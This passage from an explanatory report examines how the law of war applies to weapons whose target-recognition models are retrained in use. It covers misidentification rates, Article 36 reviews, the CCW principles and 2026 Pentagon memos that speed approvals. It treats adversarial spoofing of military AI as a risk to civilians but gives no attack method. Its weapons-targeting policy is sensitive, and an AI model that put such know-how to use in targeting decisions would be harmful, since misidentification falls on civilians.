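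These duties limit what a system may safely learn from a disguise. To take invented figures, suppose an enemy starts moving soldiers by bus, so that 5 in every 100 buses near the front are military. A detector that learned to treat buses as targets would be wrong 95 times in 100. Suppose a radio receiver also picks up military signals from 80% of the military buses and 1% of the civilian ones. Out of every 100 buses, it would flag on average 4 military buses and about 1 civilian one, so nearly one flagged bus in five would be civilian. The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends, but a commander who knew these numbers would have trouble arguing that the signal alone was enough to justify an attack when a drone could take a closer look.

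The rule of precautions can also favour an update. If a force knows that its detector confuses farm trailers with supply trucks, and has a tested version that doesn't, it will struggle to defend keeping the old one, and the fact that the old version was approved is not a complete legal defence. Whether an update is feasible depends on the circumstances, including how long installation takes and whether the new version has other faults.

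### Weapons that learn in use

Lawyers can examine only what exists at the time of an Article 36 review, so the review is hard to apply to a weapon that keeps learning afterwards. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC called for a ban on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target human beings. For the rest, it wanted human supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and scale. A system would probably be predictable enough if it could shift only one threshold within a proven bound, but probably not if it could completely revise how it recognizes tanks based on what the enemy shows it.

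Some governments have specifically addressed weapons that learn. China's 2018 position paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. One was "evolution", meaning that the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect. Another was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armed forces would want a weapon they couldn't stop, so if a weapon must have all five characteristics to count, the definition excludes nearly everything they might build. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework of use. That wording seems to allow learning within the framework.

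The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a text. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that the law of war applies in full, that humans remain responsible, and that states must carry out legal reviews of new weapons. They also agreed that states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or acquire such weapons. None of the principles deals specifically with a weapon that changes after its review. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to formulate elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

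### Fast approval against renewed approval

Supporters of faster approval argue that waiting does harm. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons and other systems for stopping drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials will issue interim approvals when they find low or manageable risk in tests. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Hegseth reissued the guidance in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

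Even a ten-day legal review is slow against an enemy who adapts quickly. If each update takes three days and the enemy changes disguise every 30 days, adding the review would reduce the share of time the detector works from 90% to 57%. If the enemy changed disguise every ten days, the detector would never work, because each update and review would take 13 days. Lawyers could shorten the delay by working alongside the engineers instead of after them.

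The Pentagon wants to build this speed into its organisation. Its Project Agincourt, which is due to produce a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, aims to create "a system built to adapt at scale", according to a letter from two of its officials. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. Combat is the most realistic of these tests, but it gives results only after a unit has fired the weapon at people.

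The case for renewed approval is strongest where an enemy would gain from the system's mistakes. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon balances rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation meant specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. An enemy seeking that result would welcome a process that let one set of officials quickly send an update to the whole force. The benefits of an update also tend to show before the harm does. A unit sees at once that its drones find more trucks, but it may take weeks to learn that some of the trucks were civilian.

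*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon press release reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, states that services will skip a second safety review when the system, its set-up and its use match those in an earlier review, unless a material change has added a new risk. An engineer can usually tell from the drawings whether a new bracket or a longer cable is such a change. No drawing shows which trucks a retrained model will misidentify, so nobody can tell whether the retraining is a material change without running many of the tests that the exemption was meant to avoid.

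The memo's approach is easier to justify for the systems it covers than for the vehicle detector. Most of their targets are drones with nobody on board, and the people harmed by delay are often the ones under attack. When a detector picks out trucks and buses, much of the harm from a hasty update falls on civilians, who have no say in how long the review should take.
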